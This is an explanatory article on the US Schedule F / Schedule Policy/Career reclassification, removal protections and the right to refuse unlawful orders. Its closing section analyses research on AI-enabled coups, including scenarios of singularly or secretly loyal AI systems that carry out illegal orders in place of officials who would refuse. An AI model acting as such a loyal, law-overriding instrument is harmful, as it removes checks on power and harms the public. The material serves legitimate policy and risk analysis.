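# Schedule F, civil service protections and the replacement of officials by AI

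## Civil service protections from the Pendleton Act to Schedule Policy/Career

Schedule Policy/Career is a category of jobs in the United States federal government. The people in these jobs are career officials, who are hired on merit and normally keep their posts when a new president takes office. Unlike most career officials, they are at-will employees, so an agency can dismiss them without the procedures and appeals that protect other career staff. President Donald Trump created the category as Schedule F in October 2020, and President Joe Biden abolished it three months later. Trump revived it under its present name in January 2025 and moved about 8,000 employees into it in June 2026.

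Most of the public dispute is about how much control an elected president should have over the officials who shape policy. The schedule also bears on a newer argument about artificial intelligence. A leader who wants something illegal done usually needs officials to carry it out, and officials sometimes refuse. If AI systems took over their work and obeyed every instruction, that obstacle would disappear. Job protections matter to this argument because they help determine what an official risks by refusing.

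### From patronage to job protection

For much of the nineteenth century, the party that won an election gave government jobs to its supporters, a practice known as the spoils system. Members of Congress and local party machines pressed their candidates on the president, and parties expected appointees to pay part of their salaries into campaign funds. The system came under strain as the government grew, with the civilian workforce rising from 51,000 in 1871 to 100,000 in 1881, according to the history in *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the executive branch, issued that rule to put Schedule Policy/Career into effect. In July 1881 Charles Guiteau, who believed the Republican Party owed him a diplomatic post, shot President James Garfield. Garfield died that September,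 and his murder turned civil service reform into a popular cause. President Chester Arthur signed the Pendleton Act in January 1883.

Congress began the merit system with the Pendleton Act, under which the government hires and keeps officials for competence rather than political loyalty. Applicants for covered jobs had to pass competitive examinations, and a new Civil Service Commission enforced the rules. Managers could no longer force covered employees to give money or services to a party, or fire them for refusing. The rules at first applied to only about a tenth of federal jobs, and later presidents extended them by order.

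The Pendleton Act did not otherwise stop managers from firing people. According to OPM, its drafters saw little danger in this because a manager who could not give the vacancy to a party worker had little to gain by firing someone. OPM wrote this history to defend its rule and emphasizes how late job protection arrived, but its dates are sound. They show that, contrary to a common simplification, the Pendleton Act did not end at-will employment in the federal government.

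General protection against removal began with the Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912. It allowed an agency to remove a covered employee only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency" of the service, and required the agency to give its reasons in writing and let the employee respond. The employee had no right to a hearing or to an appeal outside the agency. Congress gave veterans an appeal to the Civil Service Commission in 1944 and made the Commission's decisions binding on agencies in 1948. Other employees did not get a full outside review until the 1970s. OPM stresses that the right of appeal is fairly recent, but agencies have had to give a reason for removal since 1912.

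The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 replaced this patchwork with the system that still governs most career staff. Congress split the old commission's work between OPM, which took over personnel policy, and the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears appeals from employees whom agencies have fired, demoted or suspended. In 1990 Congress extended the same appeal rights to most of the excepted service, the federal jobs outside the competitive hiring rules, which the government lists in lettered or named schedules.

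### How an agency fires a protected employee

Suppose that a manager wants to dismiss a career budget analyst who finished probation years ago. The manager's agency has to follow a fixed sequence, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Actions covered* and the section after it:

1. The agency needs a cause, and the test is still the 1912 one, the efficiency of the service.
2. It gives the analyst at least 30 days' written notice with the specific reasons. It can shorten the notice if it has reasonable cause to believe that the analyst committed a crime punishable by imprisonment.
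3. The analyst gets at least seven days to answer, orally and in writing, and can submit affidavits and bring a lawyer.
4. The agency issues a written decision, again with specific reasons.
5. The analyst can appeal to the MSPB.

At the MSPB, an administrative judge hears testimony, rules on the evidence and decides whether the dismissal stands. The analyst can then appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Agencies must follow the same steps for demotions, pay cuts and suspensions of more than 14 days. These rules are in chapter 75 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. Chapter 43 gives agencies a second procedure for poor performance, which also requires notice and includes a right of appeal.

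### The exemption and the orders that rest on it

Under section 7511(b)(2), chapter 75 does not apply to excepted-service employees whose positions have a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character. The president decides which positions qualify among those the president has taken out of the competitive service, and OPM decides for those it has taken out. Congress did not define the four terms or cap the number of positions across the government that could fall under them.

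Before 2020, administrations used the exemption only for political appointees. Most of them held Schedule C jobs, a category dating from 1953 whose members normally leave with the president who brought them in. OPM concedes that Congress wrote the exemption with such appointees in mind, but argues that the wording covers jobs based on what they involve, not how their holders got them. Unions and advocacy groups are now contesting that reading in court.

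Trump first applied the exemption to career staff in Executive Order 13957 of 21 October 2020, which created Schedule F. The order covered career positions that matched the statutory terms and did not normally change hands with a new president. It pointed agencies toward people who write regulations or work in policy offices. Agencies were still reviewing their workforces when Trump left office. Biden revoked the order on 22 January 2021, before any positions had moved, according to OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025), the proposed version of the later rule.

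The Biden administration then tried to make reviving Schedule F harder. OPM (2024) presented its April 2024 rule as a way to "protect, empower, and rebuild" the career workforce. The rule defined the statutory terms to mean only political appointees. It also set procedures for moving jobs into the excepted service, with an appeal to the MSPB in some cases. Employees moved involuntarily kept the protections they had earned. OPM admitted that it could not prevent a president from creating new schedules.

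On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14171. It reinstated the 2020 order, changed Schedule F's name to Schedule Policy/Career and immediately suspended the 2024 definition and transfer procedures. It also moved the final choice of positions from OPM to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that agencies must give notice and take public comments before they make rules, but that current case law suggests presidents need not. A list that the president signs is therefore harder to challenge on procedural grounds than one that an agency issues.

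OPM still had to repeal the rest of the 2024 rule through the ordinary process. It proposed a replacement in April 2025 and received 40,500 comments. By its own count, 94 percent opposed the proposal and about 5 percent supported it. OPM published the final rule on 6 February 2026, effective 9 March. The rule did not itself move anyone into Schedule Policy/Career, but it took reclassified staff out of chapter 43. Congress had not excluded them in the statute but had allowed OPM to do so by regulation.

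The White House's Executive Order 14410 of 3 June 2026, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, made the transfers. Employees in the listed positions changed status that day, and their agencies had seven days to tell them, according to *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, a memorandum to agency heads from OPM's director, Kupor (2026). Some agencies seem to have missed the deadline, since OPM later advised any that had done so to finish as soon as possible.

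### Who moved in June 2026

The early estimate was that the schedule would cover about 50,000 people, but the June order covered about 8,000. Both figures appear in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026), the best public breakdown of the transfers. Nick Bednar, a law professor, built a dataset from the order's 229-page appendix and counted more than 4,800 positions in 54 major agencies. There are fewer positions than people because several employees can share one position description.

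According to Kupor's figures, 97 percent of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. The order also covered some people at GS-13 and GS-14, mostly in the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending and regulation. Schedule Policy/Career excludes the highest career managers, the Senior Executive Service, because they work under separate rules.

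Defense, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Treasury and Commerce had the most transfers, roughly in proportion to their size. At other agencies, the number was far out of proportion. The Office of Management and Budget listed 137 positions out of a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture, with more than 74,000 employees, listed 81.

The job titles are mostly managerial. Bednar also found policy and budget analysts, a significant number of attorneys and human resources staff, and, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, epidemiologists, physicians and health scientists. Because many of the positions concern procurement, hiring and budgets, Bednar concludes that the list has more to do with running agencies than with making policy. That conclusion rests on titles, which are weak evidence of what people do. A human resources director may well decide matters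 that OPM would call policy. The list also does not show that everyone with a given title was moved, since the Justice Department alone employs more than 10,000 attorneys, more people than the whole order covered.

Bednar, an open critic of the schedule, expects more transfers and suspects that the administration began with senior supervisors because their transfers are the easiest to defend in court. The order provides for expansion by directing agency heads to petition OPM to recommend further positions that fit the statutory terms, with a written explanation for each. The president can then add those positions by signing another order. Bednar said the first thing to watch for is immediate, unexplained dismissals.

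### The same dismissal under Schedule Policy/Career

Now suppose that the budget analyst's position is on the list. The manager can dismiss the analyst by letter and no longer has to propose the dismissal and wait for an answer before deciding. OPM's *Sample Termination Notice to Schedule Policy/Career Employee* (2026) informs the employee that the agency has already decided on termination and gives the effective date. It also states that the employee has no right to "advance notice, hearing, or appeal". The notice includes a space for the agency to give the reason if it is poor performance or misconduct.

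Under Order 14410, a Schedule Policy/Career employee loses eligibility for severance pay if the agency gives poor performance or misconduct as the written basis for the separation. The order also directs agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for outstanding work by staff in the schedule.

Some protections remain. Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule* that hiring would stay competitive, that the usual layoff rules would still apply and that agencies could not demand personal or political loyalty to the president. Existing union contracts also bind agencies for now, though Kupor told agencies to ask the Federal Labor Relations Authority whether policy-making positions belong in any bargaining unit.

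An employee who thinks their dismissal was illegal has one internal remedy, a complaint to the agency's own general counsel. That remedy matters most for officials who are fired for refusing to break the law.

### The right to refuse an unlawful order

Federal employees were once expected to "obey first, grieve later," carrying out an order before complaining about it. Congress rejected that policy in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, according to the committee report on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Follow the Rules Act*. The provision, now section 2302(b)(9)(D) of title 5, forbids managers to punish an employee for "refusing to obey an order" when obeying would break a law, rule or regulation. Since 2012, employees have been able to take a case to the MSPB even if the punishment for refusing was only a reprimand or a short suspension, according to Federal Times' *Do you have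 to obey now, grieve later* (2019).

Congress added the words "rule or regulation" because an employee lost a case. In the Federal Circuit's *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), an official who oversaw a government contract had refused an order to interfere in the contractor's personnel decisions, saying it would breach procurement regulations. The official's agency took away those duties. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that investigates reprisals against whistleblowers and other banned personnel practices, closed its investigation without granting relief. The official appealed to the MSPB and then to the court, which held that "law" in the 1989 text meant statutes only. The Follow the Rules Act of 2017 extended the protection to rules and regulations. It passed unanimously and Trump signed it, as Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders*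 recounts. *Rainey* is a fair example of the ordinary route, in which an employee can lose at every stage but a body outside the agency that gave the order decides each one.

Officials in Schedule Policy/Career do not keep this statutory right. Section 2302 protects only people in a "covered position", and the U.S. Code excludes from that term any job excepted from the competitive service because of its policy-influencing character, if the exception was made before the personnel action. OPM reads the exclusion the same way, and in its final rule describes reclassified staff as "exempt from statutory PPP coverage" (PPP stands for prohibited personnel practices). The Congressional Research Service also notes that Congress expressly excluded such positions, though the Service does not discuss the right to refuse by name. Most of Section 2302 also does not apply to some agencies, including the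 FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency.

Elsewhere in the final rule, OPM writes that these employees "retain protections" against prohibited practices, but it is referring to a substitute for the statutory protections. Order 13957 requires every agency to adopt internal rules banning the same practices that section 2302(b) bans. OPM's *Policy Template*, published in February 2026 as a model for those rules, repeats the statutory list nearly word for word, including reprisal for refusing an unlawful order. A manager who fires a reclassified official for such a refusal therefore violates agency policy and an executive order, but not the statute. Because the protection now rests on an order, a president can narrow or withdraw it without congressional approval.

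Enforcement changes more than the wording does. Under the template, the official has 15 business days to complain to the agency's general counsel, who decides whether and how to investigate and picks an "unbiased agency official" to rule on the case. A written decision is due within 60 days of the complaint. The agency head or general counsel can reopen the decision, but there is no further review. OPM's *Templates* for notices to staff make clear that the Office of Special Counsel has no role in this process. Agencies may write different procedures as long as the protections are equivalent, so practice will vary.

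The weakness is that in the large departments the general counsel, a presidential appointee and the leadership's own lawyer, may have approved the order that the official refused. The official also complains only after losing the job, whereas a protected employee normally has 30 days' notice in which to contest the removal. The template preserves the right to report violations to Congress and to inspectors general, but a report does not get anyone reinstated.

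Going to court also looks difficult. OPM officials told reporters that reclassified staff can still sue in federal district court over discrimination or retaliation, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). But the final rule cites a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Fausto*, to support its position that employees outside chapter 75 cannot contest their removals in district court. The officials most likely meant suits under separate anti-discrimination laws, which would not help someone who had refused to break a procurement regulation.

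The new rules do not require anyone to carry out an illegal order. Kupor, speaking to the same reporters, referred to staff who refuse "the lawful objectives and orders of the administration". The regulation requires employees to implement administration policies faithfully, "consistent with their constitutional oath", and makes failure to do so grounds for dismissal. When an official calls an order illegal and a superior calls the refusal obstruction, the agency itself now decides who is right, and it can dismiss the official before deciding.

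## The arguments for and against making policy officials removable at will

The Trump administration defends Schedule Policy/Career as a way to give voters control over the government they elect. Opponents argue that officials who can lose their jobs at any moment give worse advice and report less wrongdoing. The two sides also disagree about whether the schedule is legal, and the main lawsuits against it had not resolved the question by late October 2026.

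### Control by an elected president

The administration argues that because federal law contains hundreds of thousands of provisions, a president has to delegate decisions to thousands of career officials and cannot check each one. OPM concludes that these officials need an incentive to follow the president's priorities, and it expects the possibility of dismissal to provide one. It says job protections for policy staff began as a defense against the spoils system and now shield people who are "intentionally subverting Presidential directives".

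James Sherk, who worked on Schedule F in Trump's first White House, collected examples of such resistance in *Tales from the Swamp* (2022). In one, career lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division refused to work on a case accusing Yale University of discriminating against Asian American applicants. Sherk's examples mostly give the political appointees' side of each dispute, and they cannot show how common the behavior is. Still, officials who refuse lawful work because they dislike the policy are a problem for an elected government, and strong job protection makes them harder to replace.

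Opponents doubt that a lack of control is presidents' main problem. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar, 2026) argues that a president's success depends more on whether agencies have the staff and skill to carry out the law than on control, and that the public does not see tighter presidential control as a form of accountability. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a nonprofit that supports environmental and public health staff, argues similarly in a proposed complaint from Democracy Forward (2026), a legal group, that political appointees rely on career expertise to put their policies into effect.

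These replies concern results, and a supporter could accept them and still hold that an elected president is entitled to cooperative officials even if the results are worse. A better answer is that voters also elect Congress, whose statutes officials have to carry out, and a president's directive can conflict with those statutes. The accountability argument is therefore strongest for lawful policy choices and much weaker when the legality of the order is in dispute.

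### How hard removal is

OPM also argues that agencies struggle to dismiss anyone, including poor performers and people who commit misconduct. In a 2016 MSPB survey, only about a quarter of supervisors were confident that they could remove a poor performer. However, the survey measured supervisors' confidence rather than their success in removing people, and those who expect to fail may never try. It also covered supervisors across the government, most of whom do not manage policy staff.

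The schedule is an odd remedy for a general problem like this, because it covered only about 8,000 people in a workforce of more than two million. Nearly every manager who found removal too slow in May 2026 still had to use the same procedure in July. OPM answers that obstruction does the most damage in policy jobs. That is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from poor performance back to control over officials.

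OPM's legal history also suggests that agencies could control policy staff without making them removable at will. In *Leonard v. Douglas* (1963), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the removal of an employee from a policy-making job whose superiors did not think the employee would advance their policies. The court held that the removal promoted "the efficiency of the service", the same standard that protects career staff today. OPM cites the case to show that agencies once had broad freedom to dismiss policy staff. If courts still read the standard that way, an agency could remove an uncooperative policy official for cause, as long as it gave notice and reasons and defended the decision on appeal. In practice, Schedule Policy/Career removes those steps.

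### Whether a ban on political firings is enough

Supporters reject the comparison with the spoils system because the jobs remain career jobs. Agencies must still fill them on a nonpartisan basis, and internal rules forbid firing people for political reasons. OPM also compares career staff under the original Pendleton Act to most private-sector workers today, who can be fired for almost any reason except a few banned ones such as race or religion. The Act's drafters believed that neutral hiring removed the motive for political firings.

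That reasoning depends on hiring staying neutral. However, OPM introduced an essay question that asked job applicants to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would help advance it. The American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal employee union, and two other unions sued over what they called a loyalty question. On 11 September 2026, Judge O'Toole in Massachusetts ruled that the question probably violated the First Amendment and blocked it nationwide for jobs at GS-5 and above. OPM replaced the question and told agencies to ignore the answers they already had. The case did not concern Schedule Policy/Career, but it weakens the assurance that hiring rules will keep politics out of firing decisions.

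A manager may also want to fire an official for reasons unrelated to who fills the vacancy. For example, dismissing one who objected to an order can pressure the others to comply. The internal rules forbid this too, but the agency enforces them against itself, and the official cannot appeal to an outside body.

Appeals to an outside body are becoming less reliable even for officials who still have them. Bednar writes that the MSPB has "largely kowtowed" to Trump and has held that it cannot constitutionally apply the civil service statute to certain employees. Under another new rule, OPM can find that someone already working for the government is unsuitable and direct the agency to fire them. The employee's appeal then goes to OPM itself, not to the MSPB. AFGE and three other unions challenged that rule in August 2026.

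Court rulings can also come too late, so a career official who keeps every statutory right may win the case and still not return to the job. In September 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the mass firing of probationary employees (recent hires who had not yet earned full protection) was unlawful. He did not order agencies to take them back, because many had found other work and some of their posts no longer existed. The government appealed, and the appeals court heard argument in August 2026.

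### Advice, whistleblowing and expertise

Opponents mainly predict that at-will officials will keep quiet for fear of being fired. Bednar cites studies in which federal employees describe their role as giving political appointees candid information and leaving the final decision to them. If employees expect to lose their jobs for delivering bad news, appointees will hear less of it and make worse decisions. The same fear would discourage people from reporting illegal conduct, which front-line staff are often the first to see.

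Recent surveys fit this prediction. In the survey that Bednar cites, only 22.5 percent of federal employees were confident they could report a suspected violation without retaliation, compared with 72 percent in a similar 2024 survey. The share who thought their agency would not tolerate arbitrary action, favoritism or political coercion fell from 56 to 25.2 percent, and job satisfaction fell by about half, to 32.7 percent in 2025. Only about a tenth of respondents trusted their agency's political leaders, while nearly 80 percent trusted their colleagues.

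Small differences in wording cannot explain such a large drop, but the surveys cannot show what caused it. Agencies carried out mass layoffs in 2025, before the first transfers into Schedule Policy/Career in June 2026. Bednar blames the administration's treatment of the workforce as a whole. The answers also record what employees fear, and some who expect retaliation will still report a violation.

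An agency can lose expertise without dismissing anyone. Bednar describes early findings that employees who expect to lose their protection leave before the president acts, and other research links a sense of politicization to plans to quit. Supporters of at-will removal might welcome some of these departures, since an official who cannot work for the elected government has reason to leave. But the people with the best outside offers can leave most easily, and an agency cannot limit the departures to those who obstruct.

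### What happened after the Pendleton Act

The best historical evidence comes from the gradual spread of merit rules in the late nineteenth century. Among post offices, the Pendleton Act first covered only those with at least 50 employees, and the government later extended it to smaller city offices. *Strengthening State Capacity*, by Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu, uses this extension to compare changes in offices that had come under the rules with changes in those that had not. The reformed offices made fewer delivery errors and became more productive. The gains were largest in election years, when the reform reduced the usual turnover of staff.

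Diana Moreira and Santiago Pérez found a weaker effect in customs houses, which collected most of the federal government's revenue from trade. In *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, they compared the largest customs districts, where the Act required examinations for some jobs, with smaller ones where it did not. The examined staff had better professional backgrounds and stayed longer, but the districts did not collect revenue more cheaply. Managers also hired more people into jobs that were exempt from the examinations, which may have offset some of the benefit.

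Both studies support merit hiring more directly than they support protection from removal. Congress did not require cause for dismissal until 1912, so managers in the reformed offices could still fire employees for most nonpolitical reasons. Supporters of the schedule can fairly point out that it resembles the system that improved the post offices. Opponents can point to the election-year result, which suggests that much of the benefit came from avoiding political turnover. However, the workers were mostly clerks and letter carriers, and the studies measured how well they did routine work. Neither study tested whether officials protected from removal restrain a leader who wants to break the law.

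### The lawsuits against the schedule

PEER sued in Maryland eight days after Trump revived the schedule in January 2025. AFGE and another large union, AFSCME, dropped their own suit that November to join PEER's, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. The government asked the court to dismiss PEER's case, arguing that the harm was speculative because the policy might never affect anyone PEER represented. The judge paused the case from July 2025 to February 2026, when OPM issued its final rule. PEER then asked to file a new complaint. The docket in the Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump* showed no decision on that request by mid-October 2026.

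A second case has moved further. The Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, and an association of active and retired federal employees filed a new complaint in Washington three weeks after the June transfers. The government moved to dismiss it in August for lack of jurisdiction. In October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*, the plaintiffs replied with statements from seven affected members and asked the court to let them identify those members by pseudonym. The government will find it harder to call the harm speculative now that thousands of people are in the schedule. Judge Paul Friedman had not ruled by the end of October.

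The central statutory question is whether the exemption for "policy-making" jobs can cover career staff. In Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that Congress wrote the exemption specifically for political appointees. OPM argues that the words describe the job, not its holder, and adds that Congress kept the exemption when it extended appeal rights in 1990. OPM's reading of the words is more natural, but the law's purpose and four decades of practice support the plaintiffs. Even if OPM wins, a court could still find that particular jobs, such as some in procurement or human resources, do not involve making policy.

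The plaintiffs also argue that officials who had earned tenure cannot lose it without due process, the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment requires. OPM acknowledges that the Supreme Court recognized a constitutional interest in continued federal employment in *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974). *Roth v. Brownell* (1954) supports the plaintiffs more strongly, because the appeals court in Washington held that an agency had to follow the normal removal procedures even when it took away an employee's status by moving the job into the excepted service. OPM answers that Congress repealed the statutory language behind *Roth* in 1978.

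That answer addresses the old statute but not the constitutional claim. If the plaintiffs won on due process alone, the ruling would help only people who had tenure before their transfer, not those whom agencies later hire into the same positions.

### The claim that Article II overrides the statutes

Schedule Policy/Career relies on an exemption that Congress wrote. The administration also makes the broader argument that, because Article II of the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, no statute can stop a president from removing people who exercise it. If the courts accepted this argument for all federal staff, the schedule would become unnecessary, and Congress could not restore job protection by passing a new law.

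The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the argument for at-will removal of the heads of most independent agencies on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices held that Trump could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without the cause required by statute. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the commissioners exercise the president's power, so the president must be able to remove them. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history.

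How far *Slaughter* reaches depends on a distinction that Roberts mostly avoided. Constitutional law divides executive staff into principal officers, who answer directly to the president; inferior officers, who have significant authority but work under a principal officer; and ordinary employees. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court allowed Congress to restrict the removal of inferior officers appointed by department heads. Roberts wrote about "subordinates", which could cover all three groups. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this language was "extraordinarily broad".

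Bednar thinks the decision covers only principal officers, and the evidence favors that reading. The case concerned a principal officer, the majority did not overrule *Perkins*, and Roberts wrote that the Court was not ruling on officials who were not before it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, described the holding as one about principal officers. But Roberts left out the kind of reassurance about the civil service that the Court had given in earlier cases, even though the government had argued that its theory extended to every executive employee. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats both inferior officers and civil service tenure as open questions.

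A federal judge in New York addressed one of them four months later. Maurene Comey was a prosecutor rated "outstanding" in every review from 2019 to 2024 (Bednar 2026, *Can the Attorney General Remove Assistant U.S. Attorneys at Will?*). In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed her by email, citing only Article II. Comey alleged that the real reason was hostility to her father, the former FBI director James Comey, or her own perceived politics.

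On 26 October 2026, in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) held that Comey's dismissal violated the Civil Service Reform Act and that Congress had the power to impose the limits the department had ignored. The government had argued that Congress cannot restrict the removal of prosecutors because prosecution belongs to the president alone. Furman answered that nearly two centuries of Supreme Court precedent let Congress protect inferior officers, and that a lower court could not discard that precedent. In *YES!!! Court Rules that Firing of Maurene Comey was Illegal!*, the lawyer Mitchell (2026) quotes the condition for this protection, that the officer must report to a principal officer whom the president can remove at will.

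Judge Furman awarded Maurene Comey back pay and reinstatement on paper up to December 2025, when, he inferred, she took another job. The Justice Department plans to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026).

Other dismissals raise the same issue. Chuzi (2026), in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, points to a second ruling, *Comans*, and argues that both decisions matter to career workers who received similar letters. Chuzi represents fired federal employees, so this is an advocate's reading. Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, reports that in early December another judge let an immigration judge's challenge go ahead. Immigration judges are Justice Department employees who decide deportation cases.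 How the Federal Circuit handles their appeals matters more widely than a trial judge's ruling, because its precedents bind the MSPB, where most fired employees must first bring their cases.

A final victory for Comey would not restore the rights of anyone in Schedule Policy/Career. Furman enforced a statute that covered Comey's job, while OPM argues that Congress exempted the reclassified jobs from that statute. However, the ruling would confirm that Congress has the power to protect the officials in those jobs.

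## The argument that AI could replace officials who refuse unlawful orders

People on both sides of the disputes over Schedule Policy/Career assume that when an agency dismisses an official, another person takes over the work. Advanced AI might make a human replacement unnecessary, which would leave fewer officials in a position to refuse an order.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out this argument. The paper was written for Forethought, an AI strategy research organization, and discusses generals and the heads of AI companies as well as presidents. For the civil service, the relevant danger is backsliding, in which a head of state removes checks on their own power from within the political system.

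### From dependence on people to obedient AI

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Leaders depend on other people. Even a dictator needs civil servants to carry out directives and soldiers to use force.
2. Those people can get in the way. They have discretion over how they carry out an order, and they can refuse or expose one that they think is illegitimate.
3. AI could do their work.
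4. Developers could make that AI singularly loyal, so that it obeys one person or small group above the law and the institution.
5. A leader who replaced employees with such AI would therefore remove a check on the leader's power.

Few people dispute that leaders need help. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, Davidson explained that this need limits leaders even when nobody refuses an order, because they have to justify their plans in terms that supporters can accept. That makes it hard to recruit people for an open grab for power. The claim that officials restrain leaders by refusing orders needs historical evidence, since the ability to refuse does little to restrain leaders if officials rarely use it.

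The third premise is a forecast. Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as public administration and strategic planning, and they say the danger depends on systems far more capable than those of April 2025. They expect governments to automate gradually, either to improve services and save money or because a leader wants more loyal staff.

Most of the dispute is about the AI systems' loyalty, because systems that refused illegal orders would preserve the check on those orders. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to face pressure to build systems that follow the law, especially for government use, and do not expect blind obedience by default. But they worry that the pressure will fail.

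O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, are more pessimistic. Officials may resist an order because the law protects them if they refuse, because a later administration could prosecute them, or because they have moral and political commitments of their own. The three legal scholars see no reason why AI would share these motives, and expect developers to optimize government systems for obedience to the president unless the law requires otherwise. That probably overstates how obedient the systems would be by default, since AI companies already train their models to refuse some harmful requests. But a government is a powerful customer and can ask for a version that refuses less.

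Davidson and colleagues imagine a scenario in which a popular president announces that AI will work throughout the executive branch, and demands that it put presidential directives first and make only minimal checks for legality. The press objects and some officials resign, but the president goes ahead and the courts, under pressure, allow it.

In this scenario, resignations help the president because each one leaves a vacancy for AI to fill. But people still have to buy the systems, connect them to agency databases and defend them in court, and any of those people could refuse. Schedule Policy/Career makes some of them easier to remove because it covers many procurement and budget jobs. Officials in those jobs could obstruct a bad purchase, though nothing suggests that the administration chose the jobs for that reason.

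Davidson and colleagues also warn about AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and about a few people gaining exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

### Why a leader might get loyal AI without planning a coup

Leaders have ordinary reasons to want AI that does what they ask. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible routes to a coup begin with someone who wants much less than total power.

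Article II obliges the president to carry out the laws faithfully, so it does not justify software that breaks them on request. But because the president has authority over the executive branch, a demand for AI that follows presidential orders can sound like a demand for AI that works properly. On AXRP, Davidson suggested that a president could openly call such loyalty appropriate. People who accept the Trump administration's argument about Article II may also find it natural for the government's software to follow the president's orders. Davidson similarly said that a robot army loyal only to the president would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but that the text assumes human soldiers and might not clearly forbid it.

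Efficiency is another reason. In a second hypothetical scenario, engineers at an AI company want a new system to follow ethical rules as well as the law, but managers overrule them because the extra limits would reduce productivity. A government buyer could object to legal checks for the same reason. If a benefits system often stopped to question whether its instructions were lawful, people would wait longer for their payments, and some of the system's objections would be wrong.

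These arguments would get less scrutiny in an emergency. Davidson and colleagues expect that a war, pandemic or natural disaster could lead a head of state to deploy AI quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight from courts or the legislature.

The hardest problem would remain even if everyone involved wanted AI to obey the law. Suppose an AI system has replaced the budget analyst from the earlier example, and a superior tells it to withhold money that Congress has approved. The agency's general counsel says this is legal, several members of Congress say it is not, and no court has ruled. Developers have to decide in advance what the system should do. If it accepts the general counsel's opinion, the agency's leaders can get almost any order carried out by having their own lawyer approve it first. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it will sometimes block lawful orders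 from an elected government.

A human analyst faces the same choice but usually knows more about the situation. Davidson and colleagues note that AI tends to have less context than people and is easier to fool, for example with false information about recent events. Developers may also leave the conflict unresolved. In a military scenario, developers train a system to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, and it sometimes carries out illegal orders.

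Leaders do have one selfish reason to hold back. Using loyal AI would set a precedent, and perhaps leave working systems, for the next president, who may be an opponent. This should deter a leader who expects to lose power someday, but the argument is mainly about leaders who plan to stay, and it would do little to deter them.

### Firing officials and automating their work

Three weeks after Trump revived Schedule F, *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) connected AI to the removal of civil servants. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was a cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk. An official tracking it told The Washington Post that its ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines".

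Schneier and Sanders argue that a president's orders often have little effect until they change what public servants do, and that the number and continuity of those servants slow change. Changing the rules an AI system follows is much simpler than firing and replacing tens of thousands of people. One edit to a prompt could make a benefits program favor one group, and one instruction could change whom immigration agents investigate first. They grant that the same speed could help a new government do what its voters wanted. The administration's main defense of Schedule Policy/Career is also that it helps a government do what its voters wanted.

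Schedule F makes it easier to dismiss a budget analyst who refuses an unlawful order, but the agency still has to find and train a successor, who may have the same objections. An AI system could make a successor unnecessary, and the agency could give every copy of it the same instruction at once.

An agency that wants obedience may not have to replace many officials if one dismissal frightens the rest, though frightened officials can still work slowly, keep records or talk to a reporter. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that AI would not leak by default, because developers would build it to protect government secrets, and that officials might therefore give it their most controversial work.

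Unlike Schedule Policy/Career, which adds no staff, automation would also give leaders more capacity. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers. With cheap AI labor, a leader could investigate far more people and selectively enforce neglected laws against opponents.

Schneier and Sanders may make the switch sound easier than it would be. An agency would first have to buy a system, test it and connect it to old databases, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe government adoption of software as slow and clumsy. Once the system was running, changing its instructions would be easy. The agency would also depend on the supplier, and Schneier and Sanders warn that political leaders can put pressure on AI companies.

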